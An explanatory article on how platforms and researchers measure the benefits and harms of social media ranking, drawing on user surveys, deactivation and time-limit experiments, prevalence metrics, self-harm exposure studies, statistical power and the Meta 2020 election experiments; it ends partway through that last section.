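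The company then trains a model to predict the answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model whose inputs include predictions that the main system already makes and information about the user and the video. The model learns from the survey answers which combinations of these inputs go with a good rating. If light users seldom respond, Meta can give each of their answers more weight so that heavy users do not dominate. The trained model can estimate how any viewer would rate any video, even if that viewer has never seen a survey.

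Finally, the company adds the estimate to the value model as another term:

new score = old score + weight × predicted probability of a good answer

Everyone's feed now depends partly on what a few strangers said about other videos.

The estimates are often wrong. Meta used to identify people's interests with rules of thumb, and viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the resulting matches. They agree with 63.2% of the survey model's matches, so more than a third are still wrong. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Several platforms said that how well the same model worked varied by subject, for example between cats and politics.

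The wording of survey questions also strongly affects the answers. Workshop participants had often got different results when they asked respondents whether a post made them angry than when they asked whether it would anger others. People rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

Users can organize a campaign to report a post, but they can't easily organize one to answer a survey that appears at random. The company can manipulate a survey more easily than users can, by trying out wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question whose answers justify what it already wanted to do. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. That may have been a good reason,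 but it would mean the answers were not independent evidence that users wanted those posts demoted.

People can also volunteer an opinion by muting a topic or clicking "see less", but on most platforms only a few percent of users do. Users click the small X on each Facebook post more often. When Facebook added a prediction of such negative feedback to its ranking, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%.

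### Would you come back for more like this?

Most item-level surveys ask about the video that has just ended. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, instead asked people how likely they were to return to the app "to view more posts like this". It collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. Other users answered one of two older questions, about whether the video matched their interests or was worth their time.

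The researchers first interviewed eight Americans to check that people understood the question. They then compared average answers across users and types of content. Answers to the new question correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interests, so the three partly overlap. Answers to the new question shared little information with likes, watch time and other engagement.

The main test was whether a person's answer helped predict if they would come back the next day. A model that used the person's activity over the past 28 days and on the day itself was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer to the question about returning raised this to 83%. The other two questions produced no significant improvement.

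This is less surprising than it looks, since only the new question was about returning. I find the failure of "worth your time" more informative, because that question is closer to being about benefit.

Knowing whether someone thought a video was worth their time did not help predict whether they would come back. People can also expect to act against their own wishes, as when a party guest hopes that nobody will refill the bowl of chips but knows that he is very likely to eat more if someone does.

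Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict the answers and used its predictions to adjust the ranking. If the estimated chance of a "likely" or "very likely" answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus. Below 0.38, it loses points in proportion to the shortfall, so a video at 0.08 loses three times as much as one at 0.28. Videos in between keep their score because the model's predictions in that range are too uncertain.

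In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. That is about one extra session for every 3,300, and the true effect could be close to zero. Complaints changed much more, with "not interested" clicks falling by 2.6% and reports of content by 1.36%. (The paper labels these figures both as percentages and as percentage points.) The drop in complaints is better evidence of a benefit to users than the rise in sessions.

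The table compares three tests of survey-based ranking, two by Meta and one by Kuaishou:

| | Length of test | Survey answers | Engagement | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, match with interests | Not given | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | +5.2% overall | Improved, no figure given |
| Li and colleagues, satisfaction (two settings) | 7 days | "Satisfied" +0.93% and +0.53% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% | +0.042% and +0.043% |
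| Bakhshi and colleagues, likelihood of returning | 14 days | Not given | Like rate +0.17% | Sessions +0.030% |

The better survey answers in the first two rows are weak evidence, because each company judged its new ranking by the same question it had trained the ranking on. The retention figures do not have this problem, but they are tiny and cover at most two weeks.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the most promising near-term steps were wider use of item-level surveys and better measures of item quality. Their abstract states that surveys can further increase retention, but the body of the paper is more cautious. It reports that several platforms had at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention, while other surveys did not, and that the authors knew of no clear public evidence on the question. They also found no strong evidence that explaining recommendations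 to users affects retention. People outside the companies cannot yet check whether ranking by surveys improves retention over a year.

### Asking about the whole service

Some problems appear only when recommendations are viewed together. One video about a celebrity may be fine, but twenty in a row are tiresome. YouTube has therefore asked people about their homepage as a whole, with options such as too many "clickbait" videos and too few new topics. Such surveys also reach people who provide little behavioural data. POPROX, a news recommender built for research, sends its readers a short weekly survey on a five-week cycle, partly to find out whether those who rarely click are satisfied (*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes the design).

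The problem with surveys is that the answers change little when the ranking changes. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor "meaningful social interactions". The number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% compared with a holdout group. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months.

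Detecting effects that small takes very large surveys. By the usual formula, a company that wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD needs about 6,300 answers in each group. For 0.01 SD it needs about 157,000. A small company could make its users slightly happier or unhappier with every update without detecting it.

An average near zero can also hide a large effect on a few people. An average change of 1% might be a change of 10% for a tenth of users, such as people with eating disorders whose feeds fill with diet videos, and no change for the rest. A survey can overstate the benefit if the company picks a favorable time to ask, or because dissatisfied users who have quit no longer see the survey.

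### What people would have to be paid to leave

Economists often measure the benefit of a free service by the smallest payment for which someone would give it up, called willingness to accept. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) measured this among American Facebook users in October 2018, using real payments. The offer did not depend on the price a person named, so asking for more than they really wanted could not raise it and might lose them a deal they would have accepted.

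The median price users asked to give up Facebook for four weeks was $100, and the mean was $180. Multiplying the mean by 172 million American users gives a benefit of $31 billion over four weeks.

The researchers recruited 2,743 people and selected the 61% who wanted less than $102 to deactivate their accounts until just after the midterm elections. They paid a random subset of that group $102 to do so. More than 90% of those paid complied, which freed an average of 60 minutes a day. The paid group spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news (−0.19 SD), and their political views became less polarized (−0.16 SD).

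Taking a break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, life satisfaction, depression, anxiety and similar measures by 0.09 SD, roughly 25–40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy. About 80% of those who took the break said it had been good for them, and several weeks later the group was still using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group.

So people put a high price on something that seems to have made them slightly less happy. They may misjudge its value, out of habit or because they have forgotten what life is like without it. The experiment partly supports this, because four weeks without Facebook lowered the price people asked to stay off it for another four weeks by up to 14%. But taking 14% off $31 billion still leaves about $27 billion, and a month's experience should have lowered the price further if it were only a mistake.

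The other explanation is that people want things from Facebook besides feeling good, such as knowing what is happening. Well-being scales don't measure whether people get these things, so a desire theorist would say the scales miss much of what matters. Allcott and colleagues do not decide which measure should count.

Both measures have further weaknesses. A price depends on how much someone needs the money, so a student may accept $50 for something that matters more to her than it does to a lawyer who wants $500. Other studies have found that such valuations are easy to manipulate. The price may also partly reflect that everyone else is still on Facebook. Someone who would pay to have the whole service disappear might still demand $100 to be the only one who leaves. Well-being scales depend on self-reports, and people who know they have given up Facebook may say what they think the researchers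 hope to hear, although Allcott and colleagues found no sign of this. Finally, the improvement in well-being was measured only among people who asked for less than $102 to give up Facebook, which excludes those who valued it most.

### What happens when people try to cut down

Asking young adults to use social media less brought no meaningful improvement in depression, anxiety, loneliness or life satisfaction in the first three of four experiments by Bradley, Howard and colleagues. The three experiments recruited 644 iPhone users under 30, who averaged nearly three hours of social media a day. For three weeks, some carried on as usual while others were asked to keep to a limit, generally 30 minutes a day. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* summarizes all four experiments.

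But hardly anyone kept to the time limits. Of 346 people with a limit who provided later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes in even one week. For the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with a limit did not meet it on any of the 21 days, and two people met it every day. Neither use nor well-being differed significantly between the group with a limit and the control group.

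These results are good evidence that telling unmotivated young adults to cut down does not help them, but poor evidence about what would happen if people did cut down. Other findings are mixed. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which a one-hour limit reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. A 2024 meta-analysis by Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect on mental health no different from zero. It did not look at how long people had cut down for, so *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions* reanalyses the data.

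None of these experiments tested ranking. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the feed, but also messages, groups, event invitations, notifications and ads, and gains an hour a day. If she then feels better, the order of the posts may not be the reason. She may be spending more time with friends, and scrolling through a chronological feed would also have taken up that time. To measure the effect of ranking, researchers have to keep people on the service and change only what it shows them.

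Deactivating Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 SD. A new ranking would need more than half of that effect to reach even 0.05 SD, so it is unsurprising that most ranking experiments find no effect on well-being. But a better feed could in principle help people more than leaving does, because it could remove whatever was making them unhappy and keep the news and friends' photos that they lose when they leave.

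## What counts as a harm, and how is it counted?

On the most common account, which philosophers call the counterfactual account, a feed harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. People with different theories of welfare may still disagree about whether a man who watched short videos until midnight is worse off. Even people who agree about welfare need a baseline, meaning the alternative they compare the outcome with. With recommender systems, the choice of baseline often determines whether they find a harm or a benefit.

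### Worse off than with what?

Suppose a woman spends an hour on a ranked feed every evening, and someone could score how good the evening is for her:

| What she does | Score |
|---|---|
| Reads the ranked feed | 4 |
| Reads a chronological feed | 6 |
| Has no feed and watches television alone | 3 |
| Has no feed and visits a friend | 8 |

The ranked feed harms her by 2 points compared with the chronological feed. Compared with no feed, it benefits her by 1 point if she would otherwise have watched television and harms her by 4 points if she would otherwise have visited a friend. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who left Facebook did more of both.

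So a company can be right that its users are better off than they would be without the app, while a critic is right that a chronological feed would serve them better. The baseline should fit the decision. If the woman is wondering whether to delete the app, she should compare the feed with what she would otherwise do with that hour. An engineer about to launch a new ranking should compare it with the current one. A regulator may want to compare it with a safer feed the company could have built, which is harder because nobody has seen that feed running.

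How people felt before they joined is a poor substitute for any of these baselines. A girl who joins at 12 and is unhappier at 15 might have become unhappier anyway.

The strictest baseline for harm is the best possible feed. Compared with that, nearly every feed harms nearly everyone, and failing to help someone counts as hurting them. Stray and colleagues accept that the choice between the terms "harms" and "values" is sometimes only a convention. They prefer "values", partly because a list of things to avoid is too little guidance for choosing what to recommend. For example, a news app that avoids promoting false stories must still choose which true ones to show.

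### Counting the people made worse off

A simulation can compare what the same person would do on the same evening with and without a recommendation, which is impossible in real life. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated 250 residents of a grid-shaped city who go to work and then choose an outing, such as a museum or a meal. The value of an outing is the enjoyment minus the time and money spent getting there. The recommenders learned from feedback for 59 simulated days, and the researchers evaluated them on the sixtieth. They also ran the same city without a recommender, so they could compare each recommended trip with the one the resident would have chosen alone.

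| | Trips worse than not going | People worse off than with their own choice | People better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 41.5% | – | – |
| Standard recommender | 36.7% | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Filter: likely to be worth the trip | 25.6% | 31.4% | 50.4% |
| Filter: not much worse than the best option | 22.8% | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Recommender that knows each person's preferences | 17.6% | 27.8% | 53.4% |

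The standard recommender reduces harm when the baseline is staying at home, because fewer trips turn out to be a waste of time, but it harms two people in five when the baseline is the resident's own choice. It also raises the average value of a trip, so a company that looked only at the average would miss that almost as many people lost as gained.

The two cautious filters withhold suggestions that are unlikely to turn out well, which reduces the share of people harmed by about a fifth (the paper's conclusion gives roughly 30%, which its figures do not support). Even the recommender with access to everyone's preferences leaves 27.8% of people worse off, partly because it does not account for traffic or for what each person would have chosen alone. A recommender that harms nobody may therefore be unattainable, and the number of people harmed means little without the number helped and the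 size of the losses.

These artificial people all drive. Uğurel and Yabe have not checked the preferences they invented for them against those of real people, so the percentages are not estimates for Google Maps or any other real service.

### When the person would have found it anyway

A girl with an eating disorder sees an extreme diet video in her feed. If it had not been there, she would have searched for one half an hour later. According to the counterfactual account, the feed has barely harmed her, since she would soon have been just as badly off without the video.

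Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. The verdict is especially hard to accept when the second cause is another feed. Suppose Instagram showed her the video, but TikTok would have shown it to her that evening if Instagram had not. Instagram could then claim that it made no difference, and TikTok could have claimed the same if it had shown her the video first, although she would have been fine without either. One solution is to use a baseline in which both feeds are absent. Another is to give up the comparison and ask which feed actually brought about the damage, but that requires explaining what "brought about" means.

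For a designer, the problem is mostly one of quantity. The girl might have searched for one video, while the feed gave her twenty.

A feed can also cause harm without showing anything harmful, as Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show with a mathematical model. Their recommender never suggests a harmful item. At each step the user either accepts a recommendation or goes looking alone, and people who look alone sometimes pick something harmful:

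chance of harm = (1 − chance of accepting a recommendation) × harmful share of what the user picks alone

If tastes never change, the recommender that gets the most clicks also does the least harm, because every accepted recommendation replaces a search. Chee and colleagues prove that this holds however much weight the designer gives to avoiding harm.

Accepting more recommendations need not reduce harm if people's tastes move towards what they choose. Suppose a user accepts 80% of recommendations, all of them harmless, and 5% of what he picks alone is harmful. His chance of harm is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. The recommender then starts showing him strict fitness videos, which he likes and which break no rules. He now accepts 90% of recommendations, but his tastes have shifted so far that 20% of what he picks alone is harmful. His chance of harm has doubled to 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, even though he clicks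 on more recommendations and a count of harmful videos in his feed would still be zero. Chee and colleagues tested their model on film ratings with simulated choices, so how often this happens to real users is unknown.

### Who bears the harm, and how it comes about

Harms from recommender systems fall on different people. They also come about in different ways: through a single item, through the repetition of items that are harmless one by one, or through a slow change in a person. The examples in this table are illustrations:

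| | Single item | Repetition | Slow change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An ad for baby clothes after a miscarriage | Forty dieting clips in a week | Coming to feel ashamed of ordinary meals |
| Content maker | A stolen joke outranks the original | The feed passes over a new singer's songs month after month | A cook gives up recipes for stunts because stunts rank better |
| Third party | A post gives a stranger's home address | Mild jokes about one ethnic group, several a day | A viewer comes to despise his neighbours |
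| Society | A false report that polling stations have closed | So many true crime stories that a safe town appears dangerous | Voters stop believing any election result |

A moderator who checks one post at a time can recognise a home address or a false report, but no single dieting clip breaks a rule. Repeated exposure can be measured only by counting what each person saw. In a British survey by the research agency Revealing Reality, 28% of the children who had seen content promoting eating disorders in the past week had also seen dieting content ten or more times on at least one platform (*Suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorders*). To detect a slow change in people, researchers have to follow the same individuals for months and compare them with others who had a different feed.

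A single item may be harmful only to a particular person. *Not Just Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of baby products recommended after a pregnancy loss. No reviewer would flag an ad for baby products, and most people who see it are unaffected or pleased.

Ekstrand and colleagues also use an older distinction between harms of allocation, which deny people opportunities or resources, and harms of representation, which reinforce stereotypes or misrepresent a group. Job ads can cause harms of allocation if women see fewer of them for a well-paid post, which can happen even when the advertiser tries to reach both sexes equally. A list of the century's best athletes that leaves out most of the women causes both kinds of harm, because it misinforms the reader and denies those women attention that men with similar records receive.

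### Prevalence

Companies usually publish prevalence, the share of all views that are of a given kind of harmful content. If users view posts 10 million times in a day and 10,000 of those views are of graphic violence, the prevalence of graphic violence is 0.1%. A company can estimate prevalence by having reviewers check what was on the screen in a random sample of views. Prevalence is a better measure than the number of harmful posts because it counts each post in proportion to how often it was seen.

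If 10,000 out of 10 million views are of violent videos, prevalence is 0.1% whether 10,000 people see one each or 100 people see 100 each. Most of the 10,000 will probably scroll on, but the 100 may be badly distressed. A ranked feed can concentrate exposure in this way because it shows people more of what they have watched before.

Prevalence also falls if people look at more harmless posts. If total views double to 20 million and harmful views stay at 10,000, prevalence halves to 0.05% without any reduction in harm.

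The figure also depends on the company's rules. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company removes content that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders but lets people discuss these subjects so they can raise awareness and seek support. The rule is sensible, but the prevalence figure counts only violations, so a depressed teenager could see permitted posts about self-harm all evening without raising it.

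A company's figures can be accurate and still leave out how views of harmful content are distributed. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) records that an outside auditor found the company's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 "fairly stated, in all material respects". The auditor was checking the figures against Meta's criteria, which a figure can meet without showing this distribution.

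Thirty-three American states made this gap part of a lawsuit. According to Social Media Today's account of the complaint, Meta reported that only 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views contained hate speech, while an internal survey found that 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. The attorneys general later accused Meta of suppressing a survey that presented "a conflicting view" (quoted in MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025)).

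The numbers are consistent. If one view in a thousand contains hate speech and these views are spread evenly, someone who looks at 200 posts a day has an 18% chance of seeing at least one hateful post in a day and a 75% chance in a week. Users may also count some things as discrimination that Meta's rules allow. The states still have a point, because most people who read "10 in 10,000" would not guess that nearly a fifth of users had seen hate speech.

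### Asking people about bad experiences

Surveys count people instead of views. Researchers at the University of Southern California run the Neely index, which follows a representative sample of American adults over time. USC Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) gives the sample size as 1,965. Respondents report whether they have experienced something on a platform that affected them negatively or seen content they consider bad for the world. They also report benefits, such as learning something useful.

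In March 2023, one in three adults reported a recent negative experience on at least one platform. About a year later the figure was 26.75%, according to psychoftech's *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*. X had the highest rate, with more than one user in five reporting such an experience in the past 28 days.

A negative experience is not necessarily a harm. Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, had one of the highest rates of negative experiences in 2023, largely because its users kept learning of crimes near their homes. Reading about a nearby burglary is unpleasant, but a person who then locks the back door may be better off for having read it. Harm can also occur without a negative experience, as when someone enjoys a feed that is making him bitter and so has nothing to report.

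Instagram surveyed users about particular events in its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee who had led its online safety work, conducted the survey in the summer of 2021. It reached almost 240,000 users, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Meta (2024) describes the method in slides that became a court exhibit. Each person answered questions about five issues picked at random from a list of 22, including bullying, unwanted sexual advances and feeling worse about yourself because of other people's posts. Anyone who had experienced any of the five in the past seven days then answered follow-up questions about one of those experiences, such as where and how often it happened.

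Overall, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one issue that week. The 22 issues included relatively minor ones, such as seeing too many ads and the app crashing. The share who had experienced any of the 22 must have been higher than 51.6%, because nobody answered questions about more than five.

The results for single issues are more useful. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves that week because of other people's posts. More boys than girls had been bullied (14.4% compared with 8.6%). In the same age group, 19% reported seeing unwanted nudity, and about 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (Rozen, 2026) reports these figures from a deposition.

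Instagram also tried scoring each experience by multiplying the number of people who had it by how often they had it. Excessive advertising scored highest, above witnessing bullying. The score doesn't account for how bad an experience is, so a common annoyance can rank above a rare but severe harm. It also counts "10 or more times" as ten, so someone who saw a hundred self-harm posts in a week counts the same as someone who saw ten.

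Many of these experiences had little to do with ranking. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% said it had happened in private messages. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that most sexually explicit images were also sent that way. Self-harm content was more closely related to the feed, since 31.9% of those who had seen it that week said they had seen it in the main feed or in Stories.

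Mosseri also called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". He has a point, because people misremember when things happened, and only 67.5% of the respondents reached the last question, which asked their age. But only the recipient can say whether an advance was unwanted, so for some harms there is no better source than self-reports.

Instagram also put many of the survey's questions to a holdout group that had not received the recent safety changes. This provided a baseline for comparison, which most surveys lack and a rate such as 8% does not provide by itself. Users with the changes were less likely to report disturbing violent images and had less trouble posting, but they were more worried about how Instagram used their data. There was no significant difference on the other issues compared.

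### Reports, classifiers and test accounts

Companies also count how often users report a post. Reports take almost no effort to collect, and they sometimes reveal a problem the company had not thought of. But most people who have a bad experience don't report it. In the Instagram survey, they most often blocked or muted the account, and next most often closed the app. People who like harmful content don't report it either, and groups can report posts that merely annoy them.

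A classifier is a model that labels content automatically, so it can check every post. But because harmful content is rare, even a small rate of false flags can make it look much more common than it is. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million views are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 9,000 harmful views and 99,900 harmless ones. More than nine in ten flags are wrong, and counting flags would put the prevalence of harmful views at 1.1% instead of 0.1%. A company can correct for this by having people check a sample, provided the classifier's mistakes in the sample are representative of its mistakes across the platform.

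Outsiders have neither the company's view counts nor its classifiers, so some of them create test accounts. For example, a researcher registers as a 13-year-old, lingers on every sad video and records what the feed shows next. This can prove that a feed will serve such content to a child who behaves that way, but it cannot show how many children do. The test account also follows no friends or football team, whose posts would dilute the sad ones. Other outsiders search for harmful posts directly. *Preventable yet pervasive* (2023), by the British suicide-prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, examined popular posts under hashtags related to self-harm. Its subtitle uses the word "prevalence", but a count like this measures what people can find by searching, and the feed may show that material to many people or hardly any.

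### Self-harm content and English pupils

*Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest recent study of who sees self-harm content. It uses an early 2025 survey of 32,102 pupils aged 11 to 18 at 49 English schools and colleges, mostly around Liverpool and in Oxfordshire.

Of the 28,797 pupils who answered the question, 34.5% had come across content about self-harm online in the past month. The share was 42% among girls and 24% among boys. More than half of those exposed had seen it only once or twice, but 1,838 pupils, or 6.4% of everyone who answered, had seen it "several times".

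Among exposed pupils who said how they had come across the content, 66.2% ticked "It appeared in my feed or was suggested while I was browsing", 7.5% had searched for it, and 8.1% had received it from someone else. Pupils could tick more than one answer. So for most of them, there is no sign that they would have found the content anyway.

Pupils who searched for self-harm content saw more of it. Of those who had only searched for it, 30% had seen it just once or twice, compared with 59% of those who had only come across it unintentionally. Bear and colleagues suspect a loop in which searching causes the feed to show more of this content, but pupils who look for it will also find more through their own searches.

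According to the University of Oxford's *New study reveals a third of adolescents have seen self-harm content online* (2026), two thirds of the pupils who had seen such content came across it through "algorithmic feed suggestions on social media". This slightly overstates the findings, because the survey asked about online platforms in general, and a friend's post in a chronological feed would also count as having "appeared in my feed". Pupils usually cannot tell whether an algorithm put a post there.

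The survey measured exposure and did not test its effect. Pupils who had come across the content unintentionally were more depressed and lonelier than those who had not seen any. The content may have made them so, or unhappy pupils may watch things that lead a feed to show it to them. They may also notice and remember it more. Pupils answered every question at one time, so the survey cannot separate these explanations. It also did not record what the content was, so a post about how someone stopped hurting herself counts the same as one that encourages self-harm. In an earlier survey in the same series, about two thirds of pupils who had looked for such content gave reasons that could be good for them, such as finding support.

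In other surveys, people reported the effect themselves. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, 34.9% of respondents said that seeing or sharing such content worsened their mood, 1.5% said it improved their mood, and 52.8% said the effect depended on how they felt at the time. Among respondents with a history of self-harm, 76.8% said they had hurt themselves more severely as a result of what they saw. People with such a history made up about 95% of the sample, which was not random. In a broader Australian survey of 3,549 people, *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, most of those exposed said the content had worsened their mood, and a minority reported harming themselves as a result. Many, especially the young, also used social media to seek support.

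People sometimes misjudge what caused their own behaviour, so these answers are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. But ignoring them would be reckless, because an experiment that showed self-harm videos to randomly chosen teenagers for a month would be unethical.

Small differences in wording make figures from different surveys hard to compare. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens' exposure to harmful content?* (2026) reports that 34% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen high-risk content in the previous week. That is almost the same as the school survey's figure, but it refers to a week instead of a month and also covers suicide, depression and eating disorders. The foundation found that exposure had barely changed since the new British law took effect. Over a similar period, the share of teenagers in England and Wales who had seen violent content on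 social media fell from 70% to 61%, according to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026). Both findings could be right, because one kind of content can become rarer while another doesn't.

### Does the average user suffer any harm?

Sceptics can cite many of the same figures. Two thirds of the English pupils had seen no self-harm content in a month, and most of the rest had seen it once or twice. Changes to ranking have little effect on average well-being, and the experiments that asked young adults to limit their time found no clear benefit.

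People may also overestimate how badly they are affected. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The 'Social Media Addiction' Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026), describes a study in which about 2% of adult Instagram users had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, while 18% agreed at least somewhat that they felt addicted. In a second experiment, participants who first read a warning that heavy use is addictive felt less in control of their use and recalled more failed attempts to cut back. This is a problem for surveys of harm, because a question that suggests harm may lead some people to report it. Masnick also suggests that talk of addiction may do more harm than social media itself, but a two-minute experiment cannot show that.

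A common objection to using averages is that they hide harm to a vulnerable few. Suppose a feed lowers the well-being of one user in a hundred by a full standard deviation (SD) and doesn't affect the others. The average falls by only 0.01 SD, too little for an ordinary survey to detect, but on a platform with 100 million users, a million people would be much worse off. Whether small benefits to the other 99 million could make up for that is an ethical question.

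Some evidence suggests that exposure is concentrated in this way. In Revealing Reality's survey, 18% of children with low well-being had seen content encouraging self-harm in the past week, compared with 3% of those with high well-being. But the survey again measures exposure rather than harm, and the low well-being may have come first.

A finding of no average effect can hide people whom a feed harms, but it can also hide people who benefit, such as a lonely teenager who finds others with the same illness. If researchers treat every such finding as proof of hidden victims, no result could count against the claim that feeds do harm. They can test the claim by naming the vulnerable group before they look at the data, for instance girls with a past eating disorder, and recruiting enough of them to measure the effect in that group alone.

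## How can anyone tell what a ranking change causes?

If a company changes its ranking on 1 November and hostile comments fall by a tenth that month, the new ranking may have caused the fall, but so may the end of an election campaign. Comparing people who chose different feeds is no more reliable, because those people may also differ in other ways. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had picked X's chronological feed were slightly older than people on the default ranked feed and more likely to have a college degree. Assigning people to feeds at random avoids both problems.

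### Who can run which test

Only the company can give a random sample of all its users a different ranking. Outsiders have to work with volunteers or their own accounts.

| Design | Who can run it | Typical length | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The company | One or two weeks | Anything that takes months to appear |
| Holdout | The company | Six to twelve months, sometimes years | Which of many changes made the difference |
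| Audit of real feeds | Outsiders with volunteers | A snapshot | What the posts do to people over time |
| Test accounts | Anyone | Hours to weeks | How many real users see the same posts, and any effect on them |
| Browser extension that re-orders a feed | Outsiders with volunteers | Days to weeks | Use of the phone app, and posts the platform never sent |
| Paying people to switch feeds | Outsiders, if the app offers a choice of feeds | Weeks | Any ranking the app does not offer |

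None of the designs that assign individuals captures what happens when everyone's feed changes at once.

Holdouts are the best of these methods for measuring slow effects, but the company has to track people who quit. Otherwise a ranking that drives away dissatisfied users will seem to have made people happier. Holding back a safety improvement from some users also raises an ethical problem.

An audit compares what a ranking showed a person with what the same person would otherwise have seen, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter. Each person serves as their own comparison, so a few hundred volunteers can be enough. Audits are good at showing what a ranking promotes. They can also record how someone feels about a post just after reading it, but they can't show whether seeing such posts for a year changes that person.

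Browser extensions let outsiders run experiments on ranking. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. The extension intercepts the posts sent to a volunteer's browser, scores them (with a language model, for example), and moves some up or down before the page displays them. It can also put short surveys into the feed. Piccardi and colleagues ran such an experiment on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design better feeds, also used extensions.

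The extension can move posts down more easily than up because it has only the posts that the platform has already selected. If the platform selects for engagement, a researcher who wants to promote calm posts may find few to promote. The extension also works only on the website, so a volunteer who mostly reads X on a phone sees little of the new ranking.

### How many people a test needs

Even with random assignment, one group will by chance contain a few more angry people than the other. The test has to include enough people to distinguish the effect of the ranking change from that chance difference.

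The required size follows from three steps, with all effects in standard deviations (SD):

1. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard error of √(2/*n*).
2. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Luck alone produces a difference that large in 5% of tests.
3. For a real effect to pass that line in 80% of tests, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total.

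So the smallest effect a test can reliably detect is 2.8 × √(2/*n*). Solving for *n* gives:

people per group = 15.7/effect², or roughly 16/effect²

To detect an effect of 0.03 SD, a simple comparison needs 16/0.03², or some 17,800 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

Researchers need fewer people if they also survey everyone before the experiment. Most of the variation in how people feel about a political party exists before the experiment, and subtracting what the first survey predicts leaves less noise. If answers before and after have a correlation of *r*, the number of people needed shrinks to (1 − *r*²) times the original, so an *r* of 0.8 reduces 17,800 people per group to 6,400. This helps a lot with stable attitudes but very little with moods, since last month's anger hardly predicts today's.

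An experiment on Facebook shows how much a test can gain from adjusting for what is known about participants beforehand. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports on 23,377 participants, half of whom got the changed feed. By the simple formula, a test with about 11,700 people per group can detect an effect as small as about 0.037 SD. With the adjustment, the researchers put the smallest detectable effect on affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other) at 0.019 SD. Without it, they would have needed about 44,000 people per group to detect an effect that small.

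### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

That experiment was one of three that academics and Meta researchers ran together from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, took no money from Meta and registered their plans in advance. Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to observe the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had influenced the agenda. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes his assessment.

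The first experiment gave people a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram. The second removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feed. The third demoted all posts, political or not, from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. This reduced such posts from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw.

The table shows how each change affected participants on Facebook, compared with people who kept the usual feed. The figures for the first two experiments come mainly from the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

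| Change to the feed | Political content | Untrustworthy sources | Uncivil posts | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | +15% | +69% | −43% | −21% |
| No reshared posts | Almost −20% | −31% | Not given | −5% |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Slight fall | −28% | −11% | No significant change |

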